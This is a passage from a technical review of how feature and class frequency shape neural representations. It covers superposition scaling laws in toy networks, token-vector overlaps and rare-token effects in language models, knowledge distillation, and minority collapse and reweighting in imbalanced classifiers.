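The two settings also lead to different scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as a network grows. If weight decay is positive, nearly all the loss comes from features without vectors. With r represented features, it is approximately

L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ᵣ₎ pᵢ

The sum includes all but the r most frequent features. How fast it shrinks as r grows depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, and a network with m dimensions represents m features, the loss is proportional to m^(−(α−1)). When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss didn't follow a power law.

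If every feature has a vector, the loss comes from overlaps instead. The average squared overlap among many vectors in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/m. In the larger networks, the measured exponents were 1.01 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 for power-law frequencies and 0.89 for straight-line frequencies. With an α of 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by about 13% in the ideal case without overlaps, and by about half if every feature has a vector. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster than 1/m once α exceeded about 1.5. They describe the exponent in that range as approximately 2(α − 1) but didn't derive the full rule. They also use the 1/m law to interpret the losses of trained language models.

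The represented fraction depends only on the lengths of the feature vectors, so it can be 1 even when some features overlap far more than others. In a layer with m dimensions, only about m²/2 vectors can all have small overlaps of equal size, which is 450 when m is 30. The most frequent features came close to this arrangement. The rarer ones overlapped more, and in some networks their average squared overlap was near 1, meaning their vectors were almost parallel. A linear readout can hardly tell such features apart, so a rare feature whose vector is pulled to unit length may still not get a usable share of the layer.

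### Longer or shorter vectors for frequent features

In Liu and colleagues' networks with a negative γ, the most frequent features had vectors slightly longer than 1 and rarer features had vectors slightly shorter than 1. Guo and colleagues instead found shorter vectors for more frequent features. Both studies used squared error, equal loss weights, and the same architecture and distribution of strengths, but their set-ups differed in other ways.

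| | Liu and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Dimensions | 10 to 100 | 1,000 |
| Average number of active features | 1 | 10 |
| Frequency exponent | 0 to 2 | 0.2 |
| Frequent features have | longer vectors | shorter vectors |

The pull toward length 1 is the most likely cause. Guo and colleagues explain the longer vectors of rare features by interference, in an analysis where only the squared error determines the lengths. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, the squared error competes with the pull, and rarely active features contribute little to that error.

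An original example shows how a pull toward length 1 can reverse which of two features is longer. Suppose squared error alone would give a frequent feature a length of 1.1 and a feature a hundred times rarer a length of 1.2. Suppose also that, near these lengths, the loss from a deviation is proportional to the feature's frequency times the deviation squared, and that the pull toward 1 is the same for both features. If the pull is as strong as the squared-error force for the frequent feature, that feature's length settles halfway between 1 and 1.1, at 1.05. The rare feature's length is only about 1.002, even though squared error alone would make it the longer of the two.

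The example explains why frequent features could have longer vectors, but not why the rare ones were shorter than 1. Crowding might explain this. At a width of 1,000, m²/2 is far greater than the 10,000 features of Guo and colleagues, so all of them could have small overlaps. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, this was possible only above about 45 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, some rare features had to overlap strongly, and shorter vectors reduce the false outputs that such overlaps cause. The much wider range of frequencies may also contribute. Training the same network with and without the pull, at the same width and frequencies, would separate these explanations.

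The two studies disagree only about length. In both, frequent features have less overlap with others.

### Equal loss with different neurons

The training objective alone may not determine what a network learns. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks that reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. Their data had 512 features, each active in one in 64 inputs. A fixed random projection compressed these to 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and a linear readout.

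The researchers activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic, or responsive to a single feature, if this ratio exceeded 0.999. Networks trained with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron, 5 had two, and the remaining 4 had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features, yet the loss was practically the same.

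The single-feature neurons had moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to produce more of them by starting all the biases near −1. No neuron was active at first, which left the loss without a gradient, so they applied weight decay to the biases until neurons started to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network minimized the original loss. Networks trained this way had many single-feature neurons at every learning rate, and their loss was slightly lower than before. This is probably because a neuron with a strongly negative bias responds only to inputs that closely match its weights, so it starts out with few features.

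The same pattern appeared when the features had unequal frequencies. In those networks, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising long after the loss had leveled off. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. If training stops when the loss looks flat, some rare features may not yet have their own neuron, even though they would have gained one with more training.

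The results differed when networks had to recover the absolute values of differences between features. On that task, networks with more single-feature neurons had a lower loss, and negative starting biases were not enough without a high learning rate or less weight decay.

The experiment shows that the loss doesn't determine which neurons a feature uses, but leaves open whether the loss determines the overlaps between feature directions. The features already overlap in the 64-dimensional input, and training can't change that because the projection is fixed. The layer of 1,024 neurons has room for an orthogonal direction for every feature, even if many neurons respond to several features.

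### Shared neurons with room for every feature

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and co-workers studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had an orthogonal direction along its own neuron. Some neurons still ended up representing several features. According to Shi and colleagues, this happens because the random starting weights can lead the network to learn several features in the same neuron. Noise or a penalty that favors sparse activations can then preserve the arrangement. Lecomte and co-workers established this mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise cites their work as evidence that neurons can come to represent several features without a shortage of dimensions.

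One common sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. For a vector of length 1, this sum is 1 if the vector lies along a single neuron and 2 if it is spread evenly over four. The penalty therefore pushes each feature toward one neuron, but two features may settle on the same neuron if both start with their largest weight there.

Such coincidences are common unless there are many spare neurons. If each of 512 features settled at random on one of 512 neurons, about 63% of the features would share a neuron with at least one other, according to a rough estimate made for this report. With ten times as many neurons, about 10% still would. In this estimate, whether a feature shares a neuron doesn't depend on its frequency or loss weight. Two features on the same neuron both lie along its axis, so their directions overlap. A rare feature in a trained network may therefore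 share a direction by chance rather than because the loss favored sharing. Retraining from different starting weights can help distinguish these causes, since an arrangement due to chance should change from run to run.

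## What trained language models show about frequency

The effect of frequency is hard to study in trained language models because nobody has a list of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a condition under which a proposed list would be correct. Suppose the activations are always an exact sum of at most K feature vectors from the list, and the features occur in every combination. Then any list that is as economical as possible, in both its length and the number of features it uses per input, is either the same list or needs at least 2K features for some inputs. Real activations may not meet these assumptions.

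A language model's training loss has no separate term for each feature, so it doesn't distinguish a feature's frequency from its usefulness for prediction. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. A feature that is active in 1% of contexts and lowers the loss there by 0.1 lowers the average loss by the same amount as one that is active in 0.1% of contexts and lowers it there by 1. If common features have cleaner directions than rare ones, the reason may be that they occur more often or that they help more each time.

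### Tokens as features

Researchers can avoid the first problem by treating each token as a feature, since tokens are easy to list and count. Each token has a vector in the model's output matrix. The dot product of this vector with the last hidden state is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps between these vectors in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled every vector to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over all pairs of tokens. The average fell roughly in proportion to one over the width m, though the data were noisy and the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

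The vocabularies contain at least 50,000 tokens and the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap. But the average overlap is weak evidence of how training arranged them, because random vectors would produce the same trend. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is 0.00128, and random directions average 1/768, or 0.00130. The measurement does show that the tokens share the layer's dimensions and that most of them are not concentrated in a small part of the space.

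In the toy networks, frequent features overlapped less with others. Liu and colleagues didn't split their language-model measurements by token frequency, so those measurements don't show whether the same is true of frequent tokens. Their average counts every pair of tokens equally. In a vocabulary of 50,000, pairs among the 1,000 most frequent tokens make up only 0.04% of all pairs, so in a wide model those tokens could all be orthogonal to one another without visibly changing the average.

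Liu and colleagues also evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted the loss with

L = C/m^a + L₀

where the constant L₀ depends on the model family and the text collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the value of 1 in their toy networks when every feature had a vector. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. However, wider models are usually also deeper, so the fit can't separate the loss due to overlapping vectors from the loss due to having too few layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the two should shrink at similar rates in a well-proportioned model. The exponent is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish that overlap causes the loss.

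### Why even rare tokens have vectors

Ordinary weight decay left rare features without vectors in the toy networks, but every token had a nonzero output vector in the language models that Liu and colleagues examined. They conjecture that cross-entropy explains the difference. In the toy network, a feature with a zero vector and no bias has an output of zero, which is correct whenever the feature is inactive, whereas a language model's token with a zero vector has a logit of zero, to which softmax still assigns some probability.

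As an original example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the other 49,999 tokens have logits of 0. The correct token then gets a probability of only 31%, but this rises to 98% if the other logits fall to −5. Without a bias, a token can only get a negative logit if its vector points away from the hidden state, so a nonzero vector is useful even for a token that is almost never correct. The model could instead raise the correct token's logit, so this argument makes nonzero vectors likely but not necessary. Liu and colleagues add that m²/2 exceeds the vocabulary size in language models, which leaves room for all the vectors to have small overlaps. They didn't test either explanation.

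A nonzero vector doesn't guarantee a separate direction, though. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) studied tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never in its training text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Because such a token is almost never the correct answer, nearly every training step pushes its output vector away from the current hidden state. These tokens all receive similar pushes, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a model with public training data, Land and Bartolo compared each token's distance from this shared direction with how often the token appeared in training. The two correlated strongly over the whole range of counts. Judged by the length of their vectors, these tokens would count as represented, but the vectors of the rarest ones are nearly parallel, like those of the rarest features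 in some of Liu and colleagues' toy networks.

### Which tokens overlap

The average overlap is low, but a few neighbours are much closer. *LLaCO* (2026) compared 4,096 random tokens in each of several models with the rest of the vocabulary. Between 95% and 99.9% of the pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, but the cosine between a token and its closest neighbour averaged 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model.

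*Probability Signature* (2025) reports that tokens which tend to precede the same tokens, such as "/a", "/b" and "/c", have similar vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that most models of the same family also place the same tokens close together, even if their widths differ. Some of this overlap between vectors helps the model. After "I like", both "cats" and "dogs" are plausible, and similar output vectors let one hidden state give both a high probability. In the toy network with independent features, the same positive overlap would cause errors.

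Frequent tokens get some dimensions largely to themselves, but they share these as a group rather than getting one each. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of eight models had between 4 and 38 last-layer dimensions with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting the 36 such dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43% to 34%, and the model predicted rare tokens more often. Removing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference. With only those 36 dimensions left, the model mostly predicted a few very common tokens, above all "the". The effect was weak or absent in three of the eight models. In the other five, the shared dimensions raised the probability of common words together.

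Overlaps in the output matrix can also change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes all logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But if two output vectors are orthogonal and of length 1, adding the same unit vector, orthogonal to both, to each of them raises their cosine from 0 to 1/2. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes a shared shift like this to Adam, the most common optimizer for language models. Part of a measured overlap may therefore not be interference. The average cosines in *LLaCO* were 0.016 to 0.030, so any shared shift in those models was small.

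Vector length is no better a measure of how well a model represents a token. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, plotted length against frequency in OLMo-1B early in training. More frequent tokens had longer output vectors, up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, beyond which the vectors were shorter again. The model's separate input vectors had barely changed from their starting lengths. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter input vectors, and adds that these vectors settle earlier in training while those of rare tokens keep changing.

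### Effects of the optimizer

A rare token's vector may also differ from the one that minimizes the loss. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam and similar optimizers can push a rare token's predicted probability below its frequency in the data. Training pushes the token's logit up by a large amount when the token appears and down by a small amount on every other step. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the frequency. Adam divides each push by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That average is highest just after the token appears, so the upward push shrinks the most.

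For a related optimizer, RMSProp, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar calculates the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency as

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages. The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.03 at κ = 10. In simulations with random arrivals, the bias at high κ was even larger. With a common Adam setting and 4,096 tokens per step, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 80,000. Large models often train on millions of tokens per step, however, and at 4 million the cutoff falls to about one in 80 million. Kar's experiments used only small models, so the size of the effect in large ones is unknown.

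The input vectors of rare tokens also receive less training signal. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the vector of a token that occurs once in training accumulates at most 0.001% as much squared gradient as the vector of a token that occurs a million times. A rare token can therefore have a poor direction because it was trained too little, even in a model with enough dimensions for it.

### How often a fact must occur

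Researchers can also use facts to define features in advance. A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" passes its representation of Miles Davis through many nonlinear layers. For some relations, a single linear map plus a constant approximates this computation for nearly all subjects. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether this depends on how often the subject and object occur together in the training text.

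The researchers studied 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each relation, they used the model's derivatives on eight examples to calculate the map. They then used the map to edit one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The causality score is the fraction of edits that worked. For the OLMo models, they counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the actual training batches, and repeated the test at eight points between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training.

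Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. These thresholds held both early in training and at the end.

A threshold in the number of occurrences differs from a threshold in frequency, because a thousand co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens are about 49 times as frequent as a thousand in 2 trillion. In the toy theory, the best arrangement depends on frequency, and the amount of training matters only for reaching it. The result of Merullo and colleagues therefore points more to the number of examples a model needs to learn a relation than to competition for dimensions. OLMo-1B may need more examples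 because it has less capacity or because it learns more slowly, and three models are too few to tell which.

Merullo and colleagues also did not vary the frequencies themselves, and relations that occur often may also be simpler or more useful for prediction. The model's accuracy rises along with causality, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-7B, but the two differ for a few relations. For example, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time with a causality of only 44%, and these pairs had occurred together only 21 times on average. The model can evidently recall rare facts without one linear map that works for all of them.

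Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the linear maps to predict frequencies. For relations left out of the fit, their estimates of how often an object occurred were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, far better than estimates based only on the model's confidence and accuracy. But their predictions of co-occurrence counts were barely better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence correlated more strongly with causality.

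### Do narrow students drop features?

Changing a model's width is a more direct test of competition for dimensions. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) does this using distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The student's loss often levels off above zero, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to features that don't fit into the student's narrower layers.

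A distillation study with Pythia-410M as the teacher assumes that a layer can hold 1/(p log(1/p)) features of frequency p per dimension, the same expression as in the critical width of Guo and colleagues, and that the student keeps the most important features and drops the rest. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, found 28,665 features in the teacher's middle layer, with about 218 active at a time. Under the capacity assumption, these counts give 27 features per dimension and a critical width of 1,065 dimensions.

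Sarkar and Deka then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher. The excess loss in the table is this report's own calculation from their figures. Losses are in nats (natural-log units) per token.

| Student width | Features predicted to be dropped | Observed loss | Excess over the widest student | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
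| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

Sarkar and Deka fitted the predictions' scale factor of 8.97 to the observed losses. With this factor and a constant, the formula accounts for 99.3% of the variation between the students. The match is worst at a width of 768, where the prediction is most specific but the excess loss is nearly five times the predicted value.

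The widest student is the main difficulty for Sarkar and Deka's explanation. It is as wide as the teacher, which reproduces its own outputs perfectly, so a shortage of width can't explain its remaining loss, though they consider that loss consistent with a critical width slightly above 1,024. Limited training is a more likely cause. The students trained on about 490 million tokens, and 10,000 additional steps lowered the loss of the narrowest one by another 2.8%.

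The narrower students also had far fewer parameters, ranging from 18 million in the smallest student to 405 million in the largest. Any theory in which loss falls smoothly with size would fit five such points. Sarkar and Deka report that a power law in width that uses no information about features fits slightly better, although it has one more free parameter. In that fit, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on width is 0.13 instead of 0.586.

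Sarkar and Deka looked for missing features by training linear classifiers, called probes, to detect six broad concepts in the students' activations, including French, legal text and sports. All six remained detectable at a width of 128, with accuracies within 3 percentage points of the teacher's. They conclude that the students must have lost thousands of finer features instead, but they didn't check whether any individual feature was missing and list this as future work. They measured importance by the average squared activation, which rises with frequency, so their calculation assumes that students drop rare features first. Nobody observed that order in the students.

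### Readability, overlap and dedicated dimensions

Saying that a model represents a feature cleanly can mean that a linear readout recovers the feature, that the feature's vector overlaps little with others, or that the feature has a dedicated dimension. A feature with a dedicated dimension has zero overlap with others, and a feature with zero overlap is linearly readable unless its vector is too short. But a linearly readable feature can still overlap with others, so it may not have a dedicated dimension.

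A linear readout can recover a feature exactly even if its vector overlaps with others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the readout can use any vector orthogonal to those of the other features, instead of the feature's own representation vector. For example, two features might have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. The readout vector (1, −0.58) responds with strength 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second, and (0, 1.15) does the reverse. Both features can be read exactly, even though their overlap is 0.5 and each has a capacity of 0.8. A successful probe for legal text is therefore evidence that the feature can be read, but not that it has little overlap with others.

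A linear readout can recover every feature exactly only if there are no more features than dimensions. For n features with up to k active at once, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough to keep every linear readout within a fixed error, and that no arrangement can do much better. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature that is present in the activations, so a failed probe wouldn't prove that a narrow student had dropped the feature.

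Small overlaps between pairs of features can add up to a noisy readout. Suppose 218 features of equal strength are active in 1,024 dimensions, as in Pythia-410M, and their directions are random. Any two features typically overlap by only 0.03, but when one feature is read out along its own vector, the other 217 together add noise of about 46% of the signal.

A dedicated dimension is the hardest of the three to establish. If Pythia-410M has 28,665 features in a layer of 1,024 dimensions, their average capacity is at most 3.6% of a dimension, so very few could have a dimension to themselves. To show that a particular feature has its own dimension, a researcher would have to compare its vector with those of all the other features, including those nobody has identified.

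## Reweighting rare classes and tokens in classifiers and language models

Reweighting is easier to study in classifiers than in language models, because every training example has a label and researchers can count how often each class occurs. In an image classifier, a picture's embedding is the list of activations it produces in the last hidden layer. Each class has an output vector, and the dot product of that vector with the embedding is the class's logit. Engineers often give rare classes extra weight so that the network recognizes them more reliably. The extra weight might give a rare class a more distinct direction, or it might only make the network predict the class more readily from a direction it already has. Accuracy can rise in both cases, so researchers have to measure the vectors to tell which happened.

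### The weighting formulas

Suppose N training examples are divided into K classes, with n_c examples in class c, and the network assigns probability p to an example's correct class. The ordinary cross-entropy loss on that example is ℓ = −log p. The main schemes change this loss as follows.

- Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies ℓ by N/(K·n_c), which gives every class the same total weight.
- Resampling draws examples of rare classes more often. If it draws every class equally often, the expected loss is the same as with inverse-frequency weights.
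- Effective-number weighting multiplies ℓ by (1 − β)/(1 − β^n_c), where β is slightly below 1. It assumes that each new example of a class adds less information than the one before.
- Focal loss multiplies ℓ by (1 − p)^γ, often with γ = 2, so that examples the network already gets right count for little.
- Weighting each example by its own loss multiplies ℓ by ℓ, so the example contributes ℓ².

With a β of 0.9999, effective-number weights are close to inverse-frequency weights for small classes but level off for classes with well over 10,000 examples. A class of 100 examples gets about 100 times the weight of a class of 100,000, compared with 1,000 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

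Focal loss and weighting by loss base each example's weight on the network's current prediction instead of class counts, so the weights change during training. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9, the focal weight is 0.01 and weighting by loss gives 0.11. At a probability of 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 6.9. The focal weight never exceeds 1, but the loss has no upper limit, so a few very badly predicted examples can dominate training under weighting by loss.

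Some schemes adjust the logits instead. LDAM subtracts a margin proportional to n_c^(−1/4) from the correct class's logit during training, where n_c is the number of training examples in class c, so the network has to classify examples of rare classes by a wider margin. Logit adjustment adds log(n_c/N), the log of the class's share of the N training examples, to each class's logit during training. Removing this term after training makes the network predict rare classes more readily.

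### Classes that never occur together

In an ordinary classifier, every example belongs to exactly one class, so the network only has to make the correct logit larger than the others. If the K classes are equally common and training continues long enough, their output vectors end up with equal lengths and a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. The embeddings of each class's examples also converge to a single point in the direction of that class's output vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse.

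With two classes, the output vectors point in opposite directions along one dimension. With ten, every pair of vectors is 96 degrees apart and each vector has a capacity of 0.9. No class has a dedicated dimension, even though the last hidden layer usually has tens or hundreds of times as many dimensions as there are classes. Negative overlap is useful here because evidence for one class is evidence against the others.

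In the calculation for two features in one dimension, too, no loss weight made a dedicated dimension better than a shared one for features that never occur together. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain why a rare class gets a poor direction in such a classifier. Results about classes also don't apply directly to features that can occur together, such as a floppy ear and a lawn in the same photograph, because sharing a dimension can cause errors for those features.

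### When the vectors of rare classes merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found that the output vectors of rare classes can merge completely. They simplified the network by treating the embeddings as free variables and ignoring the layers that produce them. The simplified problem is to minimize

Σ_k (n_k/N) ℓ_k

where ℓ_k is the loss on class k, subject to a limit on the average squared length of the output vectors and another on that of the embeddings. These limits stand in for weight decay. Some classes are common and the rest are rare, and R is the ratio of their sizes.

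As R increased, the angles between the rare classes' output vectors shrank and were zero beyond a finite threshold. The vectors also had about the same length. A network in this state gives all the rare classes the same probability on every input, so it can't tell them apart. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They found the threshold numerically, but proved only that the vectors merge as R tends to infinity.

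An original calculation gives the threshold exactly if penalties replace the two limits. Suppose the loss includes λ_W/2 times the sum of the squared lengths of the output vectors, and λ_H/2 times the same sum for one embedding per class. With at least as many dimensions as classes, the output vectors of equally rare classes merge if and only if

n_rare/N ≤ √(λ_W λ_H)

where n_rare is the size of one rare class. Moving merged vectors slightly apart lowers the loss in proportion to the class's share of the data, but the longer vectors raise the penalty by an amount that doesn't depend on that share. If the share is too small, the vectors stay together. The same trade-off decided which features weight decay removed from the toy networks.

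Suppose the right side is 0.001. With five common and five rare classes, the rare vectors merge at a ratio of 199. With seven common and three rare classes, they merge at 142, because each rare class has a smaller share of the data at any given ratio.

Fang and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, two image collections with ten classes each. They trained VGG and ResNet networks with three, five or seven common classes and measured the angles between output vectors. The vectors of the rare classes merged once the ratio was large enough, and they merged at a lower ratio when there were more common classes. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR10 with two strengths of weight decay, the simplified model closely predicted the ratio at which the vectors merged.

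Fang and colleagues also measured test accuracy as they added examples of the common classes and kept five or six examples of each rare class. At a ratio of 1,000, when the rare vectors had merged or were about to, accuracy on the rare classes fell. The rare examples made up a smaller share of the loss by then, though their number had not changed.

### What reweighting and oversampling restore

In the simplified model, a class's size matters only because it affects the class's share of the total loss. Weighting each rare example by R, or including R copies of it, makes all the shares equal. The best arrangement is then the same as for balanced data, with equal angles and lengths.

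Preventing a complete merger takes a much smaller weight than making the vectors equally spaced. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, as before, and there are five common classes and five rare ones, with each common class 1,000 times larger than each rare one. Each rare class then has 0.02% of the examples, so the rare classes' vectors merge. A weight of slightly more than 5 on the rare examples raises each rare class's weighted share above 0.1%, and the vectors separate. They don't become equally spaced until the weight reaches 1,000.

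Reweighting restores only the arrangement of the vectors. If a class has five training images, the network still has to learn what the class looks like from those five, because copying or upweighting them adds no new images.

### Unequal angles and lengths

Rare classes can have crowded output vectors even if the network classifies every training example correctly. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, studied this case by letting the penalty on lengths become vanishingly small. The output vectors w_c and embeddings h_i then approach the directions that minimize

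½ Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + ½ Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

subject to

(w_y − w_c)·h_i ≥ 1

for every example i, where y is its correct class and c is any other class. The constraint requires the correct logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1.

At the optimum, the correct logit is 1 − 1/K and every other logit is −1/K, for both rare and common classes. With four classes, the logits are 0.75 and −0.25. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that the table of these logits determines the vectors through its singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into factors. Common classes have more columns in the table, which makes the vectors' lengths and the angles between them unequal.

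If half the classes are rare, their formula for the cosine between two rare output vectors simplifies to

cos = (s − 2)/(K − 2 + s), where s = √((R + 1)/2)

The cosine between the output vectors of rare classes is −1/(K − 1) for balanced data with K classes, and it rises as the imbalance grows. At an imbalance ratio of 7, these vectors are orthogonal, whatever the number of classes. Above that ratio, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and approaches zero as the ratio goes to infinity.

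The table applies the results of Thrampoulidis and colleagues to ten classes, five of them rare. The capacities are original calculations.

| Imbalance ratio R | Angle between two rare output vectors | Length of common relative to rare output vectors | Capacity of a rare class | Capacity of a common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96° | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 88° | 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 70° | 2.4 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
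| 1,000 | 48° | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The common classes keep almost all their capacity, while the rare ones lose most of theirs. The rare training examples still have the same margin as the common ones because their embeddings are longer, about three times as long at a ratio of 100. A class can therefore have low capacity without the network making training errors on it.

The merger that Fang and colleagues found requires stronger regularization. A network that gives several classes identical output vectors can't distinguish those classes, so it can't reach zero training error. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that a small but finite penalty doesn't cause a merger at any finite class-imbalance ratio. With balanced data, the penalty's strength changes only the scale of the vectors, but with imbalanced data it also changes their angles.

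The two models also penalize embeddings differently. Fang and colleagues average the squared lengths within each class, whereas Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum them over all examples, which penalizes long embeddings more in a large class. As the penalty approaches zero, class size affects the arrangement only through this sum, so averaging within classes instead would make the balanced arrangement optimal at every ratio. How well the angles in the table describe a real network therefore depends on how well the sum approximates its weight decay.

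Measurements partly support this prediction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on imbalanced versions of three image datasets, continuing well after training error reached zero. The vectors came much closer to the predicted arrangement than to the balanced one. Output vectors matched the prediction better than embeddings did, and the match got worse as the imbalance grew.

### Why weights can lose their effect

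In 2019, Byrd and Lipton reported that class weights lose their effect when a deep network trains long enough to separate the training data. They based this on the network's predictions and didn't measure the vectors. The constrained problem of Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggests an explanation. It has no class weights and requires a margin of at least 1 on every example, so reweighting doesn't change the final directions. Oversampling with exact copies doesn't change them either, because identical inputs have the same embedding.

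The weights do matter earlier in training. For an example that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Since

100e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6))

a weight of 100 has about the same effect as lowering the example's margin by 4.6. The network compensates by giving the example a margin that is about 4.6 larger. If the other margins are around 5, this nearly doubles the margin of the weighted example, but if they are around 100, it makes little difference. Without regularization the margins keep growing, so the effect of the weight fades.

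Replies to Byrd and Lipton proposed regularization, early stopping and losses that change the margins. Regularization keeps the lengths finite, so the class weights still affect the best arrangement, as the threshold for minority collapse shows. Early stopping ends training before the margins become large. A loss can require a permanently larger margin for rare classes, for example by multiplying each class's logits by a different factor. Adding a constant to the logits isn't enough if they can grow without limit, because the constant eventually becomes negligible, as the class weight does.

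The objection applies less to language models. The same words can continue in several ways, so a model can't reduce its loss to zero without memorizing its training text. As long as some loss remains, the loss weights affect which predictions are optimal.

### Rare cell types

More recent evidence shows that weights can help when training is short. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity. They used each loss to fine-tune three pretrained models on three collections of cells, with three random starts per combination, for 162 runs in total. They trained for at most 15 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. This amounts to early stopping, so the weights had less time to lose their effect.

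The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of predictions for a class that are correct) with recall (the fraction of the class's cells that the model finds). The table gives the average F1 score over all cell types and the average recall on rare ones for the collection from multiple sclerosis patients, where reweighting helped most. It also gives each loss's average rank by F1 across all nine combinations of model and collection, where 1 is best.

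| Loss | F1 over all classes, multiple sclerosis | Recall on rare classes, multiple sclerosis | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.656 | 0.596 | 4.56 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.721 | 0.687 | 2.78 |
| Effective-number weights | 0.716 | 0.685 | 2.44 |
| Focal loss | 0.662 | 0.605 | 3.44 |
| LDAM | 0.693 | 0.644 | 2.56 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.650 | 0.632 | 5.22 |

Effective-number weights raised precision for rare classes by 0.031 and recall by 0.054, averaged over all nine combinations. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six losses. It found more rare cells mainly because it predicted rare types more often.

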